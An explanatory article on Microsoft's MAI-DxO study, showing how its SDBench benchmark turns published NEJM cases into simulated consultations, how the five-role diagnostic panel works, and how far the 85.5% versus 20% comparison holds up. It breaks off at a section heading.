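# The study in which an AI system diagnosed 85.5% of complex medical cases and doctors 20%

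## Where do the figures 85.5% and 20% come from?

In June 2025 Microsoft AI released a study that compared an AI system with practising doctors on difficult medical cases. The system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), consists of instructions that make a language model act as a panel of doctors. The study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), reported that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 85.5% of 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). Twenty-one doctors from the United States and the United Kingdom averaged 20% on some of the same cases.

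The headline compares results from different sets of cases. The most accurate of several versions of the system correctly diagnosed 85.5% of all 304 cases, or about 260. The doctors' figure, 19.9% before rounding, covers only the 56 most recent cases, which the team had set aside for a final check. This difference does not inflate the gap, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set. The doctors worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues.

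Microsoft has since revised both numbers in a peer-reviewed version of the study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, and the revised figures are now the ones to cite. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, they are 83% for the system, 22% for doctors without reference works and 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and the internet.

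### From preprint to journal article

The 2025 version was a preprint, a manuscript that researchers post publicly before independent specialists review it for a journal. Microsoft publicised it on 30 June 2025 in a company announcement titled *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. There, King and Nori (2025) wrote that the system's success rate was more than four times that of experienced physicians, that they were still submitting the work for peer review, and that the system was not yet approved for clinical use.

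In peer review, a journal's editors send a manuscript to specialists outside the research team, who check the methods and can ask for changes or further experiments. Publication in *Science* therefore means that outside experts found the work sound enough to print. The preprint had not been through this review. Reviewers do not normally repeat the study, so publication does not mean that a second team has obtained the same result.

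The preprint's figures continued to circulate in the meantime. Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026), published on 29 June, still described the benchmark as new a year after its release. The *Science* paper came out four months later, together with a second company announcement, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

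*SDBench*, the project page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues for the study's test, lists the *Science* paper with the same title and fifteen authors as the preprint, so a citation needs the year to tell them apart. The table below compares the preprint's results with the October 2026 results, which 박 relayed from Microsoft.

| Result | 2025 preprint | *Science* paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO on the NEJM cases | 85.5% | 83% |
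| Doctors on NEJM cases, no reference works | 20% | 22% |
| Doctors on NEJM cases, with textbooks and internet | not tested | 36% |
| MAI-DxO on emergency department cases | not tested | 80% |
| Doctors on emergency department cases | not tested | 47% |

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the same 83% and 80% for the system, and adds that the evaluation was a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes.

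The system's score barely changed between the two versions, but the *Science* paper adds comparisons in which its lead over doctors is smaller. In the preprint, Nori and colleagues had listed among their limitations that the doctors could not look anything up and that the cases did not resemble everyday medicine. The new results cover both points. The system's advantage falls from roughly four times to 2.3 times against doctors with reference works, and it is 1.7 times on the emergency cases. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, accordingly opens with "more than twice as accurate", a much more modest claim than the one made in 2025.

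### Language models, reasoning models and benchmarks

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text, one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. MAI-DxO achieved its 85.5% using o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

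MAI-DxO runs on a separate language model, which supplies the medical knowledge. In the preprint, o3 alone solved 78.6% of the 304 cases with a short, plain instruction and no panel of doctors. Microsoft's instructions added about seven percentage points. Most of the headline result therefore came from a general-purpose commercial model rather than a specialised medical system.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems with each other or with people. Microsoft built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) for this study. Each case opens with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions, orders tests and finally commits to one diagnosis. A language model compares that diagnosis with the one the journal published.

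The figures 85.5% and 20% measure success on the benchmark's tasks. Whether they predict success in other diagnostic work depends on how similar that work is, both in what a diagnosis involves and in the kind of cases.

### How doctors reach a diagnosis

A patient with a cough and a fever may have pneumonia, influenza, tuberculosis or another condition. Doctors list the conditions that could explain a patient's findings in order of likelihood, and call this list the differential diagnosis. With each new finding, they reorder the list or rule conditions out, until one condition is likely enough to act on as the final diagnosis.

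The two figures count only final diagnoses. Other diseases that a doctor or AI system considered don't affect the score, so ranking the right disease second earns no credit. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested language models on both final diagnoses and differentials, the lists of diseases that could explain a patient's condition. The models were highly accurate on final diagnosis but did worse at generating differentials, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). A high score on SDBench is therefore weak evidence that a system would give a doctor a good list of alternatives to consider.

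Sequential diagnosis means getting from the first complaint to the final diagnosis by choosing questions and tests one step at a time. For a patient with a cough and fever, a doctor might order blood tests and a chest X-ray before diagnosing pneumonia. The process requires picking the most informative question or test, weighing what it may reveal against its cost and the burden on the patient, and recognising when there is enough evidence to stop.

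Nori and colleagues trace computer scientists' work on this back to a 1968 program for kidney disease and a formal treatment in 1988 by a group that included Eric Horvitz, who also co-wrote the Microsoft study. Those early systems calculated with explicit probabilities and reached expert level in a few narrow fields. They did not spread, largely because experts had to supply the probabilities linking each finding to each disease by hand. A language model learns looser versions of these associations from its training text.

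Another team's work on NEJM cases gives an idea of how much a correct diagnosis depends on evidence that arrives after the first few facts. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, split 377 of the journal's cases into successive events, about eight per case, and asked o3 for a list of possible diagnoses after each one. After the first event, the correct disease appeared anywhere on the list in 27% of cases. By the fifth, accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points. The researchers gave o3 each new event, whereas a doctor or AI system in SDBench has to ask for new information and can miss the decisive finding by choosing questions poorly.

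Doctors also divide the work among themselves. A general physician, such as a family doctor, handles a wide range of conditions across all ages and organs. A specialist, such as a rheumatologist or an oncologist, knows one area in depth. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer usually forms a first hypothesis and refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests and settles the diagnosis. All 21 doctors in the 2025 study were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in general hospital medicine. In the study, they had to take each case through to a final diagnosis, including the steps they would normally leave to a specialist.

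### The NEJM cases

The cases come from *Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital*, a series published in the journal. Researchers usually call them clinicopathological conferences, after the meetings they record at the Boston hospital. Richard Cabot, a physician there, introduced the format in 1923. An expert receives an account of a real patient's illness, reasons through the possible diagnoses in front of colleagues and proposes one. The hospital then discloses what the patient had.

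The conferences are meant for teaching, so the journal selects patients whose illness was hard to work out and instructive in hindsight. Buckley and colleagues describe the cases as highly curated and dense with information, with a bias towards rare diseases and unusual presentations of common ones. They also point out that the conferences show an idealised form of expert reasoning, which differs from diagnosis on a ward.

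Microsoft's researchers took 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025 rather than picking the hardest, so the cases are as difficult as those the journal normally publishes. The final diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a hormonally active tumour. In one case from May 2025, the doctor or AI system is first told only that a 52-year-old man in Argentina had fever, respiratory failure, shadows on his lung scans and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood.

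We should expect doctors to score low on these cases. The cases range over the whole of medicine, and a doctor who sees mostly common complaints may never have met many of the diseases in them. The doctors in the study started with a few sentences and received only the further information they asked for, whereas the expert at the original conference knows the specialist literature and has a full written account of the case. Their diagnosis also had to be close enough to the correct one that treatment would be largely the same, so naming the right general category but the wrong cause counted as a failure. The doctors had a median of 12 years in practice, but this experience did not make up for these difficulties, and the best of them solved 41%.

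Nori and colleagues call the doctors' difficulties unsurprising and write that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of cases. The 20% is how often generalists, working alone and from memory, correctly diagnosed cases that a journal chose because they had puzzled specialists or might well have. It is not an estimate of how often doctors are right about their patients.

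The same qualities make the series attractive for testing computers. Each case has a published answer to score against, new cases appear regularly, and the problems are hard enough to leave room for improvement. Researchers have used clinical case series to evaluate AI for about half a century. Buckley and colleagues note that many have long regarded the NEJM conferences as the gold standard for judging how well a program generates a differential diagnosis.

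### Earlier tests of medical AI

Most earlier evaluations of language models in medicine used exam questions. The best known come from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise in the country. A typical question gives the patient's complaint, history, examination findings and test results in one paragraph, and the candidate chooses from a short list of answers.

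Language models now score close to 100% on these exams. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. When every strong system scores near the maximum, the scores no longer show which is better or where any of them fails. According to The Express Tribune, Dominic King, who heads the health unit at Microsoft AI, told Reuters that high marks are a poor guide to practice: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

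An exam question gives the candidate the relevant facts, the results of the right tests and a handful of possible diseases, so much of the diagnostic work is already done. Guessing at random among five options yields 20% on average, the same score that the doctors achieved on SDBench, where there are no options and a random guess is almost never correct. The exam format also conceals faults in a model that would matter with real patients, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, keeping it when later findings contradict it, or ordering every available test.

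Before Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, a Google study had already found that a language model could beat unaided doctors on difficult NEJM cases. According to a commentary that NEJM published for clinicians, the model, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), worked on more than 300 of the journal's conference cases. It listed the correct disease in its differential diagnosis more often than unassisted physicians did, although the physicians also had the test results and the model had only the history of the illness.

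However, the percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable, because AMIE received a prepared summary and got credit if the right disease was among the ten it could name, whereas MAI-DxO had to gather the evidence itself and commit to a single answer.

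## How does the test turn a published case into a consultation?

SDBench replaces the patient and the hospital with software. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full text of a published case and answers requests from the doctor or AI system being tested. Another language model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis, and a cost estimator adds up the price of the consultation.

The scores therefore depend partly on how well the Gatekeeper and the Judge work. If the Gatekeeper gave hints or the Judge accepted wrong answers, the 85.5% figure would be too high. Microsoft's researchers had physicians check both models, and they found few errors. The Gatekeeper also makes up findings when the published case does not contain them, and the physicians' checks do not settle whether this makes the test easier than real diagnosis.

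### The opening and the permitted actions

One of the two- or three-sentence openings says that a 29-year-old woman entered hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and that antimicrobial drugs had not helped. From there, the doctor or AI system can:

- ask about the patient's history or physical examination in free text, for example whether she has travelled recently
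- order a specific test, such as a CT scan of the chest with contrast dye
- give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

Participants get one diagnosis per case, so they cannot try again after learning that an answer is wrong. Nori and colleagues also did not tell the doctors which of their diagnoses were correct, so the doctors could not adjust their approach from one case to the next.

Test orders have to be specific. The Gatekeeper accepts "CBC" (complete blood count) but not "blood work". A vague order would leave the choice of test to the Gatekeeper, and choosing tests is part of the skill that SDBench measures.

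The doctors sent one request at a time through a chat window, with no limit on time or the number of tests. AI systems could send several requests together, though MAI-DxO's instructions limited each batch to five questions or three tests. To find out whether this difference mattered, Nori and colleagues reran MAI-DxO on the 56 held-out cases with single requests. It solved 83.9% of them either way, but single requests reduced the estimated cost per case from $5,084 to $3,991.

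The openings differ in how much they reveal. The project page by Nori and colleagues describes them as brief and non-revealing, which fits the tonsil case. But a case from June 2025 opens with a 63-year-old woman who had breathlessness, swelling, and thickened soft tissue behind the abdominal cavity, in the middle of the chest, and around the heart and blood vessels. A doctor would learn about the thickening only from scans, so the participant starts partway through the investigation, with a clue that already excludes most common causes of breathlessness.

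### The Gatekeeper's rules

The Gatekeeper in the 2025 preprint runs on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. It has access to the whole published case, including the final diagnosis. Physicians devised its rules, which are meant to limit its answers to what a clinician could learn by asking the same question or ordering the same test.

| Request | The Gatekeeper's reply |
|---|---|
| A specific question about history or examination | The finding, in clinical language |
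| A named test | The result, without interpretation |
| A vague or very broad request | A polite refusal |
| A request for a hint or a diagnostic opinion | A refusal |
| A question or test that the published case does not cover | An invented finding that fits the rest of the case |

The rules also require the Gatekeeper to withhold scan results until the participant orders the scan. Some findings, which doctors call pathognomonic, are so characteristic of one disease that they settle the diagnosis. The Gatekeeper releases these only when the participant orders the exact test that would confirm them.

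The Gatekeeper's replies read like a medical record. In the June 2025 case, MAI-DxO asked the woman to describe her main problems in her own words. The reply listed "orthopnea requiring three pillows", polydipsia and polyuria. A real patient would say that she had to sleep propped up, was always thirsty and kept needing the toilet, and the doctor would have to recognise these as medically significant. Nori and colleagues made this simplification deliberately and describe the Gatekeeper as an oracle about the patient. SDBench therefore does not test whether a doctor or AI system can get a clear account from someone who is confused, forgetful or frightened.

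Scan and biopsy results also come as text. A participant who orders a biopsy receives a description of the cells and how they responded to stains, as a pathologist would write after examining the sample. The participant has to choose the right biopsy and understand the report, but does not have to read the slide. Doctors usually get such reports from colleagues too, so this part of the simulation is fairly close to normal practice.

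### Why the Gatekeeper invents findings

A published case contains only some of the facts someone could ask about. In early trials, Nori and colleagues found that physicians and language models often asked for details or tests that the journal had not printed. The Gatekeeper originally answered these requests with "Not Available".

The answer "Not Available" turned out to be a clue. A hypothetical patient with a long fever might have either lupus or a fungal infection. The hospital's doctors suspected the fungus, so the published case includes a fungal test result but none for lupus antibodies. A participant who orders both tests gets a result for the first and "Not Available" for the second. The missing result suggests that the hospital never pursued lupus, so the participant can rule it out without any medical reasoning. By ordering many tests and noting which ones have results, a participant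 could work out what the hospital investigated and use that to reach the diagnosis.

The reply also disadvantaged sensible participants. There are often several good ways to investigate a patient, and the hospital took only one of them. A doctor who chose another would repeatedly get no result and might abandon it.

The researchers therefore had the Gatekeeper generate realistic findings for anything missing from the case. These findings must agree with the known facts, and participants cannot tell them from real ones.

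Nori and colleagues printed a full transcript of the June 2025 case, with labels that show which replies came from the journal and which the Gatekeeper made up. MAI-DxO asked 15 questions and ordered six tests, and 12 of the 21 replies are labeled "synthetic". That count somewhat overstates how much was invented, because a synthetic reply can include real facts. For example, one synthetic reply repeats the two-month history of dry mouth that an earlier reply had taken from the published case.

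After its 15 questions, the system considered three diseases. Its leading candidate was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can thicken tissue around organs. Next came Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition in which certain immune cells, called histiocytes, build up in the body. Lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, came third. The system then ordered these tests:

| Test | Result | Origin |
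|---|---|---|
| Level of the antibody IgG4 in the blood | Normal | Invented |
| Blood count and basic blood chemistry | Largely normal | Published case |
| Two markers of inflammation | Raised | Published case |
| Biopsy of the thickened tissue | Histiocytes with the staining pattern of Erdheim-Chester disease | Invented |
| X-rays of the thigh and shin bones | Symmetrical hardening, typical of Erdheim-Chester disease | Invented |
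| Test for a mutation in the BRAF gene | Mutation present | Published case |

When the IgG4 level came back normal, the system moved IgG4-related disease from first place to third and put Erdheim-Chester disease first. The last three results then confirmed Erdheim-Chester disease, the correct diagnosis.

One invented finding changed the order of the candidate diagnoses, and two of the three confirming results were also invented. The system might have reached the same answer without them, because the real mutation result was strong evidence by itself and included the detail that the abnormal cells were histiocytes. We can't tell from a single transcript whether it would have.

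### Do the invented findings give away the answer?

The Gatekeeper has the final diagnosis in its file when it composes a finding, because otherwise it might invent a result that contradicts the patient's disease and misleads the participant. But this also means an invented result can reveal information about the diagnosis without naming it.

The physicians' review addressed the most obvious form of this problem. Nori and colleagues had a panel examine 508 replies, both real and invented. It looked for clues that leaked the diagnosis, results of tests that nobody had ordered, interpretations that went beyond the objective findings, and pathognomonic results that came too early. The panel flagged eight replies (1.6%) as potentially problematic but, after discussing them as a group, concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

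This is good evidence that open leaks are rare, though a sample of 508 cannot rule them out. A standard rule of thumb is that if a random sample of *n* replies contains no leaks, the true rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, which is 0.6% here. The doctors made about 14 requests per case, so if each request brought one reply and leaks were independent, at most about 8% of their cases would contain a leak. The true figure may well be zero. Even at the upper limit, leaks could not explain most of the system's score.

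Invented results may also mislead participants less often than real ones would. Suppose a blood test is positive in 80% of people with a certain disease. Among 100 real patients with the disease, about 20 would get a misleading negative result. The Gatekeeper is supposed to return what the test would probably have found, and for each of these patients the most probable result is positive. If it always gave that result, a participant who ordered the test would never see a false negative.

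The review was not designed to detect whether invented results match the textbook too often. A positive result for a patient who has the disease looks appropriate when a physician reads it alone. An excess would show only across many cases, for example in a comparison of how often invented and real results agree with the textbook. Researchers could also run the same cases with a Gatekeeper that does not have the final diagnosis and see whether scores fall. The preprint reports neither experiment, so the size of the effect, if there is one, is unknown.

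Doctors and AI systems used the same Gatekeeper, so tidy results would tend to raise both groups' scores. They matter more for the 85.5% figure itself than for the gap between the system and the doctors. They could still widen that gap somewhat, because a tidy result helps only participants who suspect the right disease and order the right test. The doctors, working from memory on unfamiliar diseases, probably did so less often.

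Other researchers have built sequential tests without invented findings, but these have their own drawbacks. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,834 emergency department visits by patients with abdominal pain. The AI system chooses from 12 groups of actions, such as blood tests or imaging, and receives the result in the patient's record. If the record has no result, the system is told so and is still charged for the test. Every finding is real, but the system can see only what the hospital's doctors recorded, and a missing result may again be informative. The benchmark also covers just nine kinds of diagnosis, whereas the NEJM cases can end in almost any disease.

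SDBench lets participants choose their own questions and tests, so it has to invent some findings. Buckley and colleagues don't need to, because they release the events of each case in a fixed order. Their benchmark, CPC-Bench, draws on 7,102 of the journal's conferences and contains 47,648 questions in ten kinds of task.

### The Judge's five-point scale

Two correct diagnoses can be worded differently. One doctor may write "bacterial endocarditis", an infection of the heart's inner lining, and another may add the name of the bacterium. A program that only matched words would mark one of them wrong, so the Judge, which runs on o3 in the preprint, compares the meaning of the two diagnoses, using the case file and detailed instructions that physicians wrote.

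The Judge scores the participant's diagnosis from 1 to 5, based on whether it identifies the right disease, its cause and its place in the body, and whether it is specific and complete enough.

| Score | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same diagnosis as the published one, or a correct and more specific version | Correct |
| 4 | The right disease, with a secondary detail missing or slightly wrong | Correct |
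| 3 | The right general category, but with a major error, or with an unrelated diagnosis added | Wrong |
| 2 | Only a superficial resemblance, such as a symptom without its cause | Wrong |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap; acting on the diagnosis would probably harm the patient | Wrong |

Nori and colleagues set the pass mark at 4, the score for a diagnosis that would leave treatment largely the same. A participant cannot pass by guessing several diseases, because adding an unrelated one lowers the score to 3.

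Whether an answer scores 3 or 4 decides if it passes, and choosing between the two scores requires some judgement. In the endocarditis example, Nori and colleagues treat the two descriptions as leading to identical treatment. A specialist in infectious diseases might object that the choice of antibiotic depends on the bacterium, which would make its name more than a secondary detail. Reasonable physicians can therefore disagree about some answers, so any automatic judge will disagree with some physicians.

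### Can o3 fairly score a system that runs on o3?

The most accurate version of MAI-DxO in the preprint also runs on o3, so the Judge might favour answers from its own model, for example because their wording is familiar or because they reflect the same medical misconceptions. The Judge's task limits this risk, because it only has to compare each answer with the published diagnosis, not work out what the patient had.

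To test the Judge, Nori and colleagues had physicians who worked for Microsoft independently grade two diagnoses for each of the 56 held-out cases. One came from the most accurate AI system, and the other was chosen at random from those given by the doctors in the study. The researchers then reduced every grade to correct or wrong and compared the physicians' grades with the Judge's.

The physicians disagreed with the Judge on five of 112 answers. In four of these, they thought the Judge had marked a correct diagnosis as wrong, so its errors lowered scores more often than they raised them.

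The researchers summarised the agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa was 0.70 for the AI system's answers and 0.87 for the doctors' answers. Most of this difference comes from how kappa works, rather than from the Judge being less reliable when it scored the AI system.

The formula is:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them marks an answer correct. If the Judge marks a share *J* of the answers correct and the physicians a share *P*, then:

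pₑ = *J* × *P* + (1 − *J*) × (1 − *P*)

Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. When nearly all answers are correct, two graders who mark almost everything as correct will agree most of the time by chance. Each disagreement then lowers kappa more than it would if right and wrong answers were more evenly split.

Each example below has 56 answers. The Judge rejects three that the physicians accept, and they agree on the rest. Only the share of correct answers varies between examples.

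| Set of answers | Both mark correct | Judge stricter | Both mark wrong | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct | 49 | 3 | 4 | 94.6% | 82.1% | 0.70 |
| About half correct | 27 | 3 | 26 | 94.6% | 49.9% | 0.89 |
| Mostly wrong | 8 | 3 | 45 | 94.6% | 71.7% | 0.81 |

For the first row, the Judge marks 49 of 56 answers correct and the physicians mark 52. They disagree on three answers, so observed agreement is 53/56 = 0.946. Chance agreement is (49/56 × 52/56) + (7/56 × 4/56) = 0.821. Kappa is therefore (0.946 − 0.821) / (1 − 0.821) = 0.70. The same number of disagreements gives a kappa of 0.81 when most answers are wrong, as the doctors' were.

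The first row happens to match the published value for the AI system. Nori and colleagues do not say how the five disagreements were divided between the two sets, but a split of three for the system and two for the doctors would reproduce both published figures. The Judge would then have agreed with the physicians on about 95% of the system's answers and 96% of the doctors'. These numbers show no sign that o3 favours its own model.

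The check covers only 112 answers, and the physicians who graded them worked for the company whose system they were assessing. It would be more convincing if outside physicians graded a larger sample without knowing which answers came from the AI system. Still, the Judge would have to be wrong about dozens of cases to change the overall result, and errors on that scale are very unlikely given this check.

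### The cost estimate

SDBench also estimates what each consultation would have cost. A participant could otherwise improve their chances by ordering every available scan and biopsy, which no hospital would accept. The cost does not affect whether a diagnosis counts as correct. The researchers report it as a separate result, and it has two parts:

estimated cost = ($300 × number of visits) + the prices of all tests

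A visit is an unbroken series of questions about the patient's history or examination, and it ends when the participant orders a test. Someone who asks ten questions and then orders a scan pays $300 for one visit, while someone who orders the scan after five questions and then asks five more pays $600 for two. In the June 2025 case, MAI-DxO asked all 15 of its questions before its first test, so together they would have cost $300. Participants therefore spend less on visits if they question the patient thoroughly before ordering tests.

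To price a test, Nori and colleagues used a language model to translate the participant's order into one or more Current Procedural Terminology codes, which American doctors and hospitals use for billing. The system then looked up each code in one large American health system's 2023 price list, published under federal price transparency rules. It found a matching code for more than 98% of the tests, and a language model estimated the price of the rest.

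The cost estimates are rough. Prices vary widely between hospitals, insurers and countries, so another health system's price list would give different totals. The estimates also leave out the time doctors spend writing reports, equipment upkeep and patient travel. Nori and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and call their figures first-order approximations, but argue that they are still useful for comparisons because the same method applies to every doctor and AI system.

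That argument holds for money but is weaker for the other burdens of testing. Nori and colleagues also treat price as a stand-in for invasiveness and waiting time. A scan and a biopsy can cost about the same, although only the biopsy puts a needle into the patient. Two participants with equal costs may therefore have put the patient through very different experiences. Nori and colleagues list discomfort, risk and delay among the things a practical system would have to consider separately.

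### Could the models have memorised the cases?

The language models may have been trained on some of the 304 cases, even though the journal keeps them behind a paywall. A model that had memorised a case could recognise it from the opening and name the diagnosis with little or no reasoning.

Another risk is overfitting, where developers adjust a system so closely to the examples they work with that it does worse on new ones. Microsoft's team did not retrain any language model for MAI-DxO, but they repeatedly revised its instructions while testing it, and could have ended up with ones that happened to suit the cases they were using.

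Nori and colleagues guarded against both problems by holding out 56 cases, all from 2024 and 2025. They used the other 248 during development. The developers could not see the 56, and nobody ran any version of the system on them until the methods were final. Most of the 56 were published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised those cases.

MAI-DxO's accuracy did not drop on the held-out cases, as it should have if the system had relied heavily on memory or overfitting. In the test of single and batched requests, the system solved 83.9% of the held-out cases, or 47 out of 56. Its standard version solved 81.9% of all 304. Other AI systems showed the same pattern, and MAI-DxO kept its lead over plain language models.

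The team also ran MAI-DxO on the case of the 63-year-old woman on 26 June 2025, the day the journal published it. The model could not have seen the article during training, yet the system reached the correct diagnosis. This is only one case, but it is the clearest example of a correct answer without memorisation.

Together, these results rule out memorisation as the main explanation for the system's high score, but it may still have contributed. With 56 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 83.9% runs from roughly 72% to 91%, so a drop of several percentage points could go unnoticed. The held-out cases may also have been easier than the older ones, which would hide a drop. The doctors' results can't be used to compare the difficulty of the two sets, because the doctors saw only the held-out cases.

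A caption in the preprint describes the held-out cases as "provably outside the training corpora", but the main text says only that most of them appeared after the models' training data ended. The models could have seen the published text of the rest. A stricter analysis would report results separately for the cases published after each model's cut-off date.

The protection also weakens with time. A language model trained in 2026 could have learned from every case in the set, including the held-out ones. The preprint may add to the problem, because it is free to read and contains the June 2025 case from its opening to the final diagnosis. Anyone who tests a newer model on SDBench will need newer cases to rule out memorisation.

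### What changed in 2026, and who can use the test

The version published in *Science* kept the basic design. According to the project page by Nori and colleagues, the Gatekeeper still invents realistic results when a case does not contain them, and a diagnosis that scores 4 or 5 still counts as correct. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese press account of the new paper, reports that the system simulates some results missing from the original records.

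The main changes are to the cases and the base model. DoNews reports that 325 emergency department cases were added and that the main results for MAI-DxO use OpenAI's GPT-5 instead of o3. EconoTimes describes the original and added cases as parts of a single benchmark. The physicians' checks described above come from the 2025 preprint, so they apply to a Gatekeeper running on o4-mini and a Judge running on o3. The checks need repeating if other models are used in these roles.

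The project page also describes a new split of the cases into training, validation and test sets. Developers can use the training set to improve their systems, and published results combine the validation and test sets. The preprint's headline figure likewise mixed development cases with held-out ones. A system's score on the test set alone is the strongest evidence of how well it works on new cases.

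Outsiders can now use SDBench. In June 2025, King and Nori wrote that neither the benchmark nor MAI-DxO was publicly available, and that they were looking for ways to release the benchmark. Microsoft has since published the benchmark's code and the instructions for the Gatekeeper and the Judge. Access to the cases varies:

| Cases | Who can use them |
|---|---|
| NEJM cases | Anyone who obtains a licence from the journal |
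| Cases from MIMIC, a collection of hospital records without patients' names | Researchers who complete training, obtain credentials and accept a data use agreement |
| Five invented cases in the style of NEJM | Anyone |

The five open cases let people try out the software, but Nori and colleagues warn against using them to report a system's diagnostic performance. An independent team therefore needs a licence from the journal to check the results on the NEJM cases. With that licence and the published code, the team could also measure how much scores change when the Gatekeeper does not have the final diagnosis, an experiment missing from the preprint.

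## How does the AI system work through a case?

MAI-DxO works in rounds. In each round, a language model writes out a discussion among five imaginary doctors, then asks the patient questions, orders tests or gives a final diagnosis. If it asks questions or orders tests, it reads the answers or results and begins another round.

MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, software that guides an existing language model through a longer task step by step. Microsoft did not train a new model for it. Nori and colleagues developed the instructions with physicians and refined them mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then used the same instructions with o3 and models from other companies.

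The instructions tell the model to weigh evidence according to probability theory, but the preprint describes no program that calculates the probabilities. The model writes them as text, like the rest of its output.

### Five roles for one model

In the preprint, a single model plays all five doctors, although some descriptions suggest that several AI systems confer. King and Nori wrote about orchestrating multiple language models, and the Chinese technology site ITHome, in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), described AI agents debating possible diagnoses. The table shows the five doctors' tasks, with examples from the first set of tests that MAI-DxO ordered for the 63-year-old woman in the June 2025 case.

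| Role | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Ranks the three most likely diseases by probability and revises the ranking after each finding | IgG4-related disease first, Erdheim-Chester disease second, lymphoma third |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best separate the leading diseases | Adds a blood count, basic blood chemistry and markers of inflammation to the IgG4 test |
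| Dr. Challenger | Points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis | Notes that bone involvement could put Erdheim-Chester disease first |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little | Approves the order because the tests are cheap and none is a duplicate |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent | None, because this role works silently |

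Dr. Challenger is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency to hold on to a first impression when later findings contradict it. Doctors are prone to anchoring, and Nori and colleagues saw signs of it in o3 when the model worked without the panel.

In the transcript, the remarks for the different roles appear together in one message, which suggests that they all draw on the same record of the case. The roles also share o3's medical knowledge, so none of the five can suggest a disease that o3 has not learned about. Five human doctors would have trained in different places and seen different patients, so one might recognise a disease that the others had never encountered. The panel can help o3 use knowledge that it would otherwise neglect, but it adds no medical facts beyond those in the instructions.

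One plausible reason this helps is that a language model produces each fragment of text from the text that precedes it. Once the model has written down a rival diagnosis and an objection to the leading one, both can influence which test it orders next. Nori and colleagues offer another hypothesis. Training a model for general use may leave it with tendencies that do not suit diagnosis, and the panel's instructions may override them.

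### From discussion to decision

A typical round goes as follows:

1. The model reads the opening of the case and all the replies so far.
2. It updates the ranking of diseases.
3. It proposes questions or tests, raises objections and considers the cost.
4. It chooses one action: ask questions, order tests or diagnose.
5. If it has asked for information, the Gatekeeper replies and the next round begins.

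Nori and colleagues call the discussion a "Chain of Debate" and write that the panel reaches a consensus, but they describe no vote or rule for settling disagreements. Because one model writes every panel member's part, consensus here means only that the model ends the discussion by writing down one action.

The panel may diagnose once its certainty exceeds a threshold. The preprint does not give the threshold's value or explain how the system measures certainty. If the threshold is too low, the system will settle on wrong answers early, and if it is too high, the system will order tests it does not need.

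In the June 2025 case, the system asked five questions in each of three rounds and ordered three tests in each of the next two. According to the reasoning printed with the first test order, a high IgG4 level would strongly support the leading diagnosis, and the test is inexpensive. The text for Dr. Challenger mentions the bones but still puts the blood test first because it is quicker and cheaper.

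After the normal IgG4 result, the system ordered the biopsy, the leg X-rays and the genetic test in one batch. According to the text for Dr. Challenger at this step, the X-rays would be useful even if the biopsy pointed to lymphoma, because lymphoma seldom produces the bone pattern typical of Erdheim-Chester disease.

In the text for Dr. Stewardship, the biopsy is approved under a "tissue-proof rule". Nori and colleagues do not explain this rule, but its name suggests that the panel must obtain a tissue sample before committing to certain diagnoses. The full instructions therefore probably contain more medical guidance than the short descriptions of the five roles.

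Ordering three tests together saves the patient time, but no result arrives early enough to make another test unnecessary. If the biopsy had been conclusive, a doctor ordering one test at a time might have skipped the X-rays. This may be why MAI-DxO's tests cost less in the experiment that limited it to one request at a time.

Before submitting the model's diagnosis, the system sends the model a message that begins "Are you quite sure about your diagnosis?" The message prompts the model to check whether it has considered all the relevant alternatives and whether another question or test could confirm the diagnosis or rule it out. It also includes instructions to prefer questions and cheaper or less invasive tests, and not to repeat any. The model can then resume the investigation or give its diagnosis again. In the June 2025 case, it repeated its diagnosis of Erdheim-Chester disease, which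 became the final answer.

### The five versions of the system

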